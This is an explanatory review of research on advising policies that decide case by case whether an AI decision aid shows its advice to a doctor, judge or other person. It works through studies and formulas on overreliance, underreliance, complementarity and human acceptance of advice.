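# When an AI adviser should show its advice: decision-support policies built on models of human reliance

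## Why AI advice is sometimes better withheld

An AI decision aid gives a person information or a recommendation before that person makes a final choice. Judges in the United States consult computed risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and radiologists consult models that propose a diagnosis. Here, *advice* means any such output, whether a recommended answer or a risk score. Most aids show advice in every case, which is called *always-on advice* below. A smaller line of research studies systems that decide case by case whether to show advice, using a rule called an *advising policy*. For example, a simple policy might show the pneumonia score to first-year doctors, but to senior radiologists only when the X-ray is blurred.

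Showing people AI advice can leave them worse off, even when the advice is already available. They may drop correct judgments in favor of wrong advice, and reading the advice takes time. In textbook decision theory, free information never harms someone who weighs it perfectly. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should I stay or should I show?* that this guarantee fails when the value of information is measured by the decisions people actually make.

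A hospital doctor whose patient is short of breath must use the history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to decide whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia. An AI model trained on similar records gives a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of pneumonia. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians this kind of decision, using written cases based on real patients. One analysis covered a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong. Clinicians chose the right treatment for the conditions concerned 62% of the time without AI, but 50% of the time when they saw these predictions.

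### Two orders of work

The doctor can see the score in one of two orders. In the concurrent order, it appears next to the X-ray from the start. In the sequential order, the doctor first records a judgment, say "pneumonia unlikely", then sees the score and may revise. Researchers strongly favor the sequential order. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Of these, 20 used the sequential order and 4 used the concurrent order, including some that used both. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) gives a hospital example of the sequential order, ClearRead Xray, which offers its diagnostic advice after the radiologist has made an initial interpretation. Hundreds of institutions in 13 countries use it.

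If a doctor records a judgment before seeing the model's score, the advising system can use that judgment, along with the doctor's stated confidence if the form collects it. If the score must appear together with the X-ray, the system can only predict what the doctor would have concluded. Wolczynski and colleagues note that advice helps only when it contradicts the expert, and that contradictions also slow experts down because they have to reconcile two opinions. The system can therefore concentrate on disagreements, and estimate whether the model or this particular doctor is more likely to be right and whether the doctor would accept the advice.

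Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a policy of this kind for pretrial risk predictions, with the person's first estimate as one of its inputs. A drawback of this sequential order is that the doctor must form a view on every case before seeing any advice, so the AI cannot save the work of a first reading.

### Reliance and complementarity

*Reliance* is the degree to which a person's final decision follows the advice. A doctor who ends up with the model's answer in 95 cases out of 100 relies on it heavily, and whether that is wise depends on how often the model is right. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. The table shows the possible outcomes for a patient who has pneumonia when the doctor and model disagree at first.

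| Doctor's first judgment | Model's advice | Doctor's final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | The advice corrects an error |
| No pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Underreliance |
| Pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Overreliance |
| Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia | The doctor rightly holds firm |

Cases in which the doctor and the model initially agree are harder to classify. Suppose both miss the pneumonia and the doctor leaves the decision unchanged. Under an older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe, this counts as overreliance because the final decision matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a convention in 2023 that excludes such cases because the advice changed nothing. The *acceptance rate* also excludes them, since it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the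 advice.

Withholding the score protects the doctor from overreliance, but it also prevents the score from correcting the doctor's errors. It does not directly help with underreliance, since a doctor who ignores good advice is no better off for not seeing it. An advising policy therefore has to distinguish cases where advice would mislead the doctor from those where it would correct an error, before anyone knows the true diagnosis.

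The standard of success in this field is *complementarity*, which means that the person with AI help does better than either the person or the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as L_team < min(L_human, L_AI), where each L is the average error on the same set of cases. If the doctor errs on 20% of X-rays and the model on 15%, the pair must err on fewer than 15%. Ferrario and colleagues also list the measure's limitations. It requires the true answers, so nobody can compute it when the decision is made. A person and an AI that both perform poorly can meet it by doing slightly better together. It also counts a tiny gain as much as a large one and ignores the time and effort involved.

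### How always-on advice performs

Most experiments fall short of complementarity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment had to report the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper measures effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where people chose among fixed options, as the doctor does, this second g was −0.27.

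In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. Showing the model's confidence or explaining its output, the usual ways of improving that arrangement, made no significant difference, but the relative skill of the person and the AI did. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair performed well below the AI alone (g = −0.54).

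Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In sorting bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

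Newer models have not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The release of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and on those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a wider margin than in the earlier analysis (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so neither analysis's average predicts much about a given hospital.

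There is also good reason to doubt that these numbers show the limit of what people can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. The estimate was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. Still, a doctor who has used a tool for a year and seen how the patients fared has had far more chance to learn when to rely on it than a volunteer in a typical experiment.

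The averages also don't show that hiding advice would help. In the hotel-review task, people would have scored 14 points lower without the AI. The problem there was presumably that they rejected too much good advice. To justify withholding advice, we need evidence from individual cases, and Noti and Chen found some in data from an earlier pretrial experiment. Participants first estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of predictions and strictly more accurate in 36%. In 32% of those more accurate cases, the person's prediction got worse after they saw the algorithm's estimate. That is roughly one in nine of all predictions, in an experiment where advice improved predictions on average.

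Showing people AI advice sometimes makes them less accurate overall. Giacchetta and colleagues found that people distinguished fraudulent emails from legitimate ones correctly about 79% of the time without advice, but about 76% of the time when they saw a model's label for every email. In another of their tasks, naming the object in a noisy photograph, always showing a short list of candidate answers raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. A single rule of always showing or always hiding advice would therefore have been wrong for one of the two tasks.

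### Learning to defer, selective prediction and advising policies

Three designs sometimes show the doctor no AI output, and writers often mix up their names. The designs differ in who makes the decision and in what causes no output to be shown.

In *learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, either the model or a person decides each case. With X-rays, for example, the model either makes the diagnosis without a doctor or abstains and leaves it to the doctor. Developers train the system on the errors of both, so that each case goes to whichever is likely to do better.

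*Selective prediction* is an older method in which the model abstains when its confidence falls below a cutoff. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. The basic method does not involve a human. Sending the rejected cases to a person is an extension, which *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) calls algorithmic triage and distinguishes from settings where a human makes every decision.

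An *advising policy* is meant for those settings. The doctor decides every case, and the policy controls only what the doctor sees. Unlike the other two designs, it therefore requires an estimate of how seeing the advice would change the doctor's decision.

Selective prediction, learning to defer and an advising policy can handle the same film differently. Suppose a model has a 65% chance of being right about a faint shadow, while the doctor on duty is right on only half of such films and tends to follow the model's score. A selective predictor with an 80% cutoff abstains, an advising policy shows the score, and learning to defer assigns the case to the model instead of the doctor. Now suppose that on a clearer film the model is 90% likely to be right and a senior radiologist 95%. The selective predictor shows its answer, and learning to defer leaves the film to the radiologist. An advising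 policy hides the score if this radiologist usually yields to confident scores. If the radiologist ignores them, showing the score makes little difference.

Advice does not necessarily make hard, uncertain cases easier. In the email task, Giacchetta and colleagues tried a rule that showed advice on the emails a classifier was least sure about, and it never did better than showing no advice. Their own policy, which estimated how much the advice would change people's error rate, reached about 81% when it could show advice on up to 30% of the emails.

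Selective prediction can also filter advice, as in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. One group of clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of suspect predictions, while the model's other predictions for the same patient stayed on the screen. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% with bad advice and 62% without AI. They failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. These results did not fully match the usual assumption in simulations of such systems, which is that people decide as if there were no AI when advice is withheld. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by consulting the true diagnoses, which a working system cannot do.

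### A precedent at Mission Control

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, had already proposed choosing a display for its effect on the viewer's decision. They worked on screens for the engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If an engine malfunctioned during a burn, these engineers had to read crowded panels of pressures and temperatures and quickly decide whether to continue, stop or reroute fuel. Horvitz and Barry's measure, the *expected value of displayed information*, relies on two models. A reference model uses every sensor reading to estimate which fault is present. A second model predicts what the operator will do, and how quickly, after seeing only some of the readings. Extra readings should be displayed if they improve the operator's predicted action, delay included,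 as judged by the reference model. Expert trainers built the second model by removing from the reference model the distinctions that trainees do not yet make. The Vista-II system, in service from 1993, used only part of this approach. It ranked possible faults and responses. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes how it replaced a summary of the diagnosis with a detailed one when the probability of a fault passed a threshold. Controllers could adjust the threshold and use a menu to override the system's choice of display. The live system did not use the models of operators' beliefs. Horvitz and Barry thought these were better suited to training, since only experts made real-time decisions, and they worried about the labor of building them by hand. They hoped that future systems would learn such models from data.

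## The rule for showing or withholding advice

Horvitz and Barry chose what to display by predicting how an operator would act after seeing it. By the same reasoning, a system should show advice when the person is likely to make fewer errors with it than without it. Applying this rule requires estimating how often the person errs alone and how often they err after seeing the advice. The AI's accuracy affects only the second estimate and does not fully determine it.

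### A disagreement, worked through

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about whether each of 100 chest X-rays shows pneumonia. Only two answers are possible, so exactly one of them is right about each X-ray. Suppose the model is right about 60 and the doctor about 40. If the system hides the model's answer and the doctor keeps their first judgment, the doctor gets 40 right.

If the system shows its answer, accuracy depends on how often the doctor switches to it when it is right and when it is wrong. A doctor who switches half the time in both cases makes 30 good corrections and keeps 20 correct judgments, which raises accuracy by 0.10. A doctor who accepts right advice 50% of the time but wrong advice 80% of the time makes the same 30 corrections but keeps only 8 correct judgments. Showing the advice then lowers accuracy by 0.02, even though the model is still more likely to be right than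 the doctor.

| | Right decisions where the model is right (60 films) | Right decisions where the model is wrong (40 films) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice hidden | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Doctor accepts half of all advice | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Doctor accepts 50% of right advice, 80% of wrong advice | 30 | 8 | 38 |

A doctor could accept wrong advice more readily than right advice, because people are easier to persuade when they are hesitant. This would happen if the doctor were correct but hesitant on the films where the model is wrong, and confidently mistaken on the films where it is right.

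In general, let p be the chance that the model is right when the two disagree, a the acceptance rate for right advice and w the acceptance rate for wrong advice. Showing the advice changes accuracy by

p × a − (1 − p) × w.

At p = 0.6, this is positive only if the doctor accepts right advice at least two-thirds as often as wrong advice. The doctor in the last row of the table falls just short, accepting right advice 50% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

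If the doctor cannot tell right advice from wrong, so that a equals w, showing helps whenever p is above one half. A model can be accurate overall and still fall below that, because p is its accuracy only on cases where it and the doctor disagree. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of films, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 14% of films, and the model is right on about a third of those. Showing the advice then helps only if the radiologist accepts right advice at more than twice the rate of wrong advice.

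Disagreements also take time, which a hospital has to convert into errors before subtracting it from the gain. Suppose a department would use up to 50 minutes of a doctor's time to prevent one wrong decision, and each disagreement takes three minutes to resolve. The time penalty is then 3/50, or 0.06 of an error, which reduces the gain from 0.10 to 0.04. At six minutes per disagreement, the penalty is 0.12, which exceeds the gain, so the system should withhold the advice even though it would have improved accuracy. If the advice appears next to the X-ray from the start, the system has to multiply both the gain and the time penalty by the chance of a disagreement.

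### From one case to a policy

Giacchetta and colleagues state the rule in general form. Let x stand for everything the system knows about a case before the person decides. The chance that the person errs without advice is r0(x), and the chance that they err with it is r1(x). The *value of showing* is the difference,

r0(x) − r1(x).

In the X-ray example, r0 is 0.60, while r1 is 0.50 for the doctor who accepts half of all advice and 0.62 for the one who falls for wrong advice. In the paper, r0 and r1 are averages over the people who might receive the case. The rule therefore suits a group of doctors, and fitting it to one doctor requires estimating r0 and r1 for that doctor.

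A policy's overall error rate equals the average of r0, which is the same for every policy, minus the values from the cases where it shows advice. If there is no limit on how often it can show advice, the best policy therefore does so exactly when the value is positive. Showing may be limited because advice is expensive to produce or because a hospital wants few interruptions. If the policy can show advice in at most a share B of cases, it should show it in those with the highest values.

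The paper's main theorem is that the best policy under a budget B shows advice when its value is at least the larger of zero and the (1 − B) quantile of the values, the level that only a share B of cases exceed. The theorem assumes that values vary smoothly enough for ties at the cutoff not to matter.

Suppose the values of showing advice for ten patients are 0.12, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and five negative numbers. With a budget of 30%, the policy shows advice for the top three patients and prevents an expected 0.28 errors in total. With a budget of 80%, it could show advice for eight patients, but because the cutoff never drops below zero, it shows advice only for the five with positive values and prevents an expected 0.32 errors.

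In the proof, the cutoff acts as a penalty on each showing. A hospital that knows how large this penalty should be can therefore use it as the cutoff and drop the budget. Because the penalty is the same for every showing, one that applies only when doctor and model disagree has to be included in the value itself, as in the X-ray example.

Economists have derived the same kind of rule for rationing a scarce treatment among patients. Here the treatment is the advice, which affects the doctor's decision, not the patient's condition. A simpler rule is to show advice whenever the AI is more likely to be right than the person, which is how Giacchetta and colleagues describe Noti and Chen's policy for pretrial predictions. The two rules give different results in the last row of the table above, where the model is more accurate but showing its answer still does harm.

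### When the estimates are wrong

A doctor can't see the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so a real policy has to use estimated values. Estimating them from recorded decisions requires assumptions. Giacchetta and colleagues prove two limits on the damage that bad estimates can do.

Let e be the typical size of the estimation error (its root mean square over all cases), s the share of cases in which the policy shows advice, and t its cutoff. Compared with never showing advice, the policy can raise the error rate by at most

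e√s − t × s.

Suppose e is 0.05 and the policy shows advice in a quarter of cases. The first term is then 0.025. With a cutoff of 0.10, the second term is also 0.025, so the policy cannot do worse than showing nothing. With a cutoff of zero, it could add up to 2.5 errors per 100 decisions. The danger is greatest where advice often harms and the budget is generous, because the cutoff then drops to zero and the policy shows advice in every harmful case whose value the system mistakenly estimates as positive.

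The other limit is on how many more errors the estimated policy makes than the best possible policy. If the best policy would show advice in a share s* of cases, the difference is at most e√(s + s*) errors per decision, or about 0.035 when both shares are a quarter and e is 0.05. The difference is often much smaller, because an estimation error has no effect when both policies treat the case the same way.

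These limits are more useful for understanding the risk than for certifying a product, because calculating e would require the true values of showing advice, which nobody can observe directly.

### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

For comparison, Giacchetta and colleagues used a simpler rule that shows advice wherever a classifier is least certain. This uncertainty rule sets r0 equal to the classifier's uncertainty and r1 equal to zero, which amounts to assuming that advice removes every error. The estimated value of showing advice is therefore never negative, so the rule always uses its whole budget.

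The comparison used two sets of recorded answers. In the first, 300 people each judged 20 emails from a collection of 1,000 as fraudulent or legitimate, either alone or with a model's label. The second covered 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories. Some people classified them unaided, and others used a *prediction set*, a short list of candidate answers that an AI model builds to contain the true one with a chosen probability. For each test item, the researchers took an answer given with advice if the policy would have shown advice, and an answer given without advice otherwise.

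On the emails, where always-on advice did harm, the uncertainty rule's accuracy fell steadily as its budget grew, to the always-on result of 76%. The learned policy's accuracy fell from a peak of 81% to about 78% at budgets of 70% or more, slightly below the 79% people reached without advice. At those budgets, the policy's cutoff was zero and it showed advice on just over half of the emails, including some where it wrongly predicted a benefit. The first error limit allows for this kind of loss.

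Hiding the list could help only a little on the photographs, where always showing it gave about 85%. The learned policy passed 85% with a budget of 70% and reached about 86% at 90%. The uncertainty rule did reasonably well, but it matched the learned policy only at budgets of 80% or more, when most photographs came with a list.

The quality of the advice also limits how much a policy can help. When the researchers built the lists to contain the true answer 99% of the time instead of 95%, 387 of the 1,200 photographs came with a list of all 16 categories, which is useless as advice. With these lists, no policy clearly beat always showing them.

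How the system estimates the two error rates also matters. One alternative was a single network trained on all the answers, with the presence of advice as just another input. The network learned to treat advice as making little difference, and its estimates of the benefit of advice were slightly positive almost everywhere. On the emails, it therefore showed nearly all the advice, and accuracy was 76%, the same as with always showing advice.

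The researchers' own estimator handles each possible true answer separately, because advice can reduce one kind of mistake while adding another. Suppose a certain type of email has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Without advice, people miss 40% of the fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of the legitimate ones, for an overall error rate of 19%. If advice halves the misses to 20% but doubles the false alarms to 20%, people catch more fraud, but the overall error rate rises to 20%.

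The gains in these tests are small. The email test set had 200 messages, so the two-point gap between the learned policy and no advice is about four emails. The repeated runs changed the networks' starting points but kept the same test emails. The tests also reused old answers, and in the same researchers' live user studies, people who received advice under the policy did better than people who requested it themselves on only one of the two tasks. The case against the uncertainty rule is stronger than the case for this policy, because the rule has no way to withhold advice when it is harmful. Selective prediction has the opposite flaw, because it hides advice whenever the AI is unsure, even if the person would do worse alone.

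### Counting the same evidence twice

Estimates of r0 and r1 can show that advice does harm, but not why. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of advice into the benefit an ideal reasoner would get from the AI's information, which is never negative, and a penalty for the way the actual person misuses it. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the benefit.

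The misuse they study is called correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. For example, a radiologist sees a shadow on a film and suspects pneumonia. A model given the same film also predicts pneumonia, and the radiologist becomes much more confident, even though much of the model's prediction rests on evidence the radiologist had already counted.

In the mathematical version, the person estimates a quantity, such as the severity of an illness, and the loss is the squared error. The evidence consists of many small clues of equal quality. The person averages the clues they hold, and the AI averages its own. Three numbers describe the precision of the information, meaning one divided by its variance: τ0 for background knowledge, τH for the person's clues and τA for the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.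 The person knows how precise each source is, but treats them as independent. With advice, the average squared error is

1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA.

Without advice, the expected squared error is 1/(τ0 + τH). In the expression for the error with advice, the λ term is the error added because the AI's clues overlap with the person's. Advice therefore increases the expected error when the person already has more than half of the AI's clues (λ above 1/2) and the AI's precision is below (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1).

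For example, if τ0 and τH are both 1 and the overlap is two-thirds, the person's average squared error alone is 0.50. Advice from an AI with a precision of one-third raises the error to 0.51. Advice stops doing harm once the AI's precision reaches two-thirds, and at a precision of 1 it lowers the error to 0.48, which is better than either could do alone. Above a precision of about 1.11, the AI alone does better than the assisted person. If the overlap were below one half, advice would help this person however weak the AI. If it were above three-quarters, the assisted person would never be the best choice. The person alone would do best until the AI became the more precise of the two, and after that the AI alone would.

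Withholding advice is therefore right in this model when the AI is weak and uses much the same evidence as the person, but it stops being right as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues show that the overlap in evidence stays roughly constant if better models only pick up more clues from the same pool. The overlap could fall if the AI gets a new source of data that people do not see, or if it is trained to predict what people miss.

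In the model, precision and overlap describe a whole field of work, or at best a type of case, so the result does not help a hospital choose between two similar patients. The harm in the numerical example is also slight, at 0.51 against 0.50.

### Gathering less information

Advice can lower decision quality even when people reason perfectly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies advice that arrives before a person has finished investigating. A doctor sees a risk score, decides whether to order tests or read old records, and then chooses a treatment. The doctor interprets the score correctly and keeps gathering information as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth the effort. The paper evaluates the decision without counting that effort, much as a patient would.

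In one of its examples, 30% of patients have a mild condition that treatment helps a little (a payoff of 1), 10% have a severe condition that it helps a lot (a payoff of 3), and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful (a payoff of −3). Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. The cost of testing depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Without AI, the doctor tests patients before deciding whether to treat them, and the average payoff is 0.364.

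Now an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, for an average payoff of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. For everyone else, neither treatment nor the effort of further testing now seems worthwhile, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them, including the patients with the mild condition who would have benefited. The accurate advice lowers the average payoff from 0.364 to 0.300, about 18%. But the doctor's own payoff, which subtracts the effort of testing, rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

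Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers decision quality when there are only two possible states of the world, for any set of actions and payoffs and a broad family of information costs. A decision that depends only on whether a patient has pneumonia is one such case. With three or more states, advice can draw the doctor's attention away from a distinction that still matters.

The researchers also give an exact test of whether advice can do harm. They calculate, for each belief a doctor might start from, how good the decision will be after the doctor has investigated as much as seems worthwhile. Advice replaces the starting belief with one of several possible beliefs, which average out to the original. No advice can do harm if the quality curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, but some advice will do harm if the curve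 is not convex.

Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice exists, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. At intermediate levels, the advice is good enough to discourage testing but not informative enough to replace that testing. Perfect advice, which reveals the true state, always leads to the best decisions. Making advice easier to interpret can also worsen decisions, because people then rely on it sooner.

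The paper offers no rule for withholding advice. It recommends that organizations track whether people order fewer tests and check fewer records once they have the AI. Based on its model, though, one remedy might be to delay the advice until the doctor has finished investigating, which is close to the sequential order. This would work less well if doctors investigated less because they knew that advice was coming.

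### Reluctance to deviate

Advice can also change which errors people fear. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain, and turns out to be wrong, may face more blame than if there had been no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra personal loss for errors made against the advice. This loss could come from audits and lawsuits, or from people's common tendency to feel losses more than gains. The judge in their model is otherwise ideal, shares the designer's goals and knows how reliable the advice is.

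If releasing a dangerous defendant and detaining a harmless one are equally bad errors, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 50% or less. If releasing a dangerous defendant against the advice brings an extra loss as large as the loss from either error, the judge releases only those whose risk is 33% or less after a recommendation to detain. Defendants between 33% and 50% then stay in jail, even though the judge, having already taken the recommendation into account, thinks they are more likely harmless than dangerous.

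McLaughlin and Spiess consider two ways to limit the damage. The designer can have the algorithm make the distorting recommendation less often, so that it advises release in some cases where it would have chosen detention if it were deciding alone. Or the algorithm can withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. If withholding a recommendation causes no extra loss, some policy of this kind always does at least as well as either the person or the AI alone.

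The same logic applies to risk scores, which people tend to read as recommendations. The proposal is to hide the middle scores and show the high and low ones. In one example, the person and the AI each hold one equally useful piece of evidence, and the AI's scores run from 25% to 75%. With the same losses as for the judge above, the paper's formulas imply an error rate of 37.5% if the person sees no scores and 34.9% if they see every score. Hiding scores between 40% and 60% lowers it to just over 34%. A person who felt no extra loss would have an error rate of 33.3% if they saw every score, and hiding any of them would only raise it.

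This policy hides advice on the least certain cases, which are the ones where the uncertainty rule showed it. It does so because a score near the middle of the range carries little information about what to do, yet can make one of the choices feel risky. If people felt no such pressure, the AI's uncertainty would not be a reason to withhold the score.

In the extreme case, any recommendation is worse than none. This happens when the person stands to lose a lot by going against the advice and the AI has far less information than they do, so they follow weak advice instead of using their own better knowledge. This is less likely with a more accurate AI, which should also produce fewer mid-range scores, so a policy of this kind would withhold advice less often.

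Accuracy alone therefore does not predict how improving an AI changes the value of showing its advice. When people count evidence twice or investigate less, a modest improvement can make harmless advice harmful before further improvement makes it useful. A hospital that installs a new version of its model can keep its old estimates of how doctors perform unaided, but needs new data on how they decide with the advice.

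## Predicting how a person will decide and respond to advice

To estimate the value of showing advice, a system has to predict how likely the person is to decide the case correctly without help, and how likely they are to switch to the advice if it contradicts them. If the person's first answer is not on record, the system must also predict that answer.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about a film, the model is right with probability p, and the system predicts a single chance q that the doctor will switch. Both acceptance rates, a and w, then equal q, and the gain from showing the advice reduces to

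q × (2p − 1).

If p is 0.7, the gain is 0.32 for a doctor who switches 80% of the time and 0.04 for one who switches 10%. With a time penalty of 0.06 per disagreement, the system should show its advice only to the first doctor. But the system can't predict from a single switching rate, q, that a fairly accurate model will mislead a doctor. It needs either separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice or a record of the doctor's confidence, which it can use to detect that the model is usually wrong on the films where this doctor hesitates.

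| Input | Use in predicting unaided accuracy | Use in predicting acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Case features | Some kinds of film fool most people | Some kinds of film leave people unsure |
| First answer | Hints at how the person weighs the evidence | Reveals whether the advice would contradict them |
| Stated confidence | Helps if it tracks accuracy | Confident people switch less often |
| The AI's confidence | Bears on which of the two is right | People may give confident advice more weight |
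| Past behavior | Gives the person's own error rate | Gives their record of following advice |

### Predicting the unaided decision

In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) modeled how people make decisions from the facts of a case. Online workers saw six facts about a patient, such as age and blood glucose, and judged whether the patient had diabetes. The logistic model multiplies each fact by a weight and turns the total into a probability that the worker will answer yes. Because people weigh facts differently, the researchers estimated a range of plausible weights from the 53 participants who worked without AI. When a new person enters a first answer, the system can discard the weights that would have predicted the opposite answer.

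When the system has not yet seen a person's answers, it can use only the average of these weights. That average correctly predicted 67% of unaided decisions, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Even a perfect prediction of a decision would not show whether the decision was right, so the system also needs past cases with known answers.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimates the person's chance of being right and weighs it against the AI's. The study compared displays adapted to these estimates with a display of the AI's confidence. When the AI was wrong and less than 70% confident, people made better decisions with one of the adaptive displays.

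### The confidence threshold

The simplest acceptance model assumes that people take advice when they feel unsure. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, write C for a person's confidence in their own answer and τ for a threshold:

- if C > τ, the final decision is the person's own answer;
- if C ≤ τ, the final decision is the AI's answer.

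The threshold may differ between people and from one moment to the next. If F(C) is the chance that the threshold lies below the person's confidence C, the person follows the AI with probability 1 − F(C). For example, if thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a doctor who is 70% sure follows the AI 30% of the time.

Mahmood and colleagues used this model to change the advice itself, rather than to decide when to show it. An AI's mistakes do no harm when people ignore its advice, so the team trained an image classifier to concentrate on cases where people feel unsure. To find those cases, they had 206 people label 500 images of everyday objects and dog breeds. They treated agreement between people as a stand-in for confidence and trained a network to predict it for other images.

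In a live test with 130 people, those using a standard AI classified 68% of images correctly, while those using the retrained AI classified 75% correctly. On its own, the retrained AI was less accurate than the standard one (67% versus 73%). On the half of the images where the network predicted high confidence, the retrained AI was right only 64% of the time, but the people using it were right 85% of the time. They must have ignored much of its bad advice on these images, as the threshold model predicts. The researchers did not check whether the model predicted individual decisions, and they had stopped training both AIs early to keep them near human accuracy.

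Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one of their studies, 27 graduate students solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. In the 206 trials where the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 36% when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For example, someone with a 60% chance of switching would have about a 47% chance if they were one point more confident.

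Thresholds that vary could produce this pattern, but a single fixed threshold cannot, because everyone below it would switch and nobody above it would. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

### Acceptance that depends on past agreement

In the threshold model, an unsure person always follows the AI. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that an unsure person follows it only with probability r and otherwise keeps their own answer. They set

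r = 1 − D,

where D is the share of the person's confident cases in which the AI contradicts them. The idea is that people lose trust in an AI that disputes what they feel sure of, whether or not it is right.

Oddly, this assumption implies that someone who makes confident errors would reject some of a flawless AI's advice. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of the films they feel confident about. A flawless AI would contradict them on the other 10%, so r would be 0.9, and the radiologist would reject its advice on a tenth of the films they were unsure about. An AI that copied the radiologist's confident judgments would keep r at 1, but it could never correct the confident errors.

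Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that, under certain conditions, a single model cannot both match people's confident judgments as closely as possible and be as accurate as possible where people are unsure. They therefore train two models. The aligned model learns to reproduce people's answers, mainly on cases where they are confident. The complementary model learns the true answers, mainly on cases where people are unsure.

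For each case, the system shows the prediction of either the aligned model or the complementary one. Ideally it would choose by the person's confidence, but that is hard to observe, so in practice it shows the prediction of whichever model is more confident. That should be the aligned model for a picture of a parachute, which people recognize easily, and the complementary model for a picture of a terrier. This shortcut provably does almost as well as choosing by the person's confidence if the models' confidence is accurate and the aligned model is the more confident one wherever the person feels sure.

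They tested the system on the images from Mahmood and colleagues' study, with simulated people who were right 65.1% of the time unaided.

| AI system | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, ideal switch | 80.4% | 74.8% |
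| Two models, practical switch | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the single model trained for joint accuracy, which are differences of 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points. The simulated people followed the acceptance rule that the system assumes, so the test cannot show whether real people follow it.

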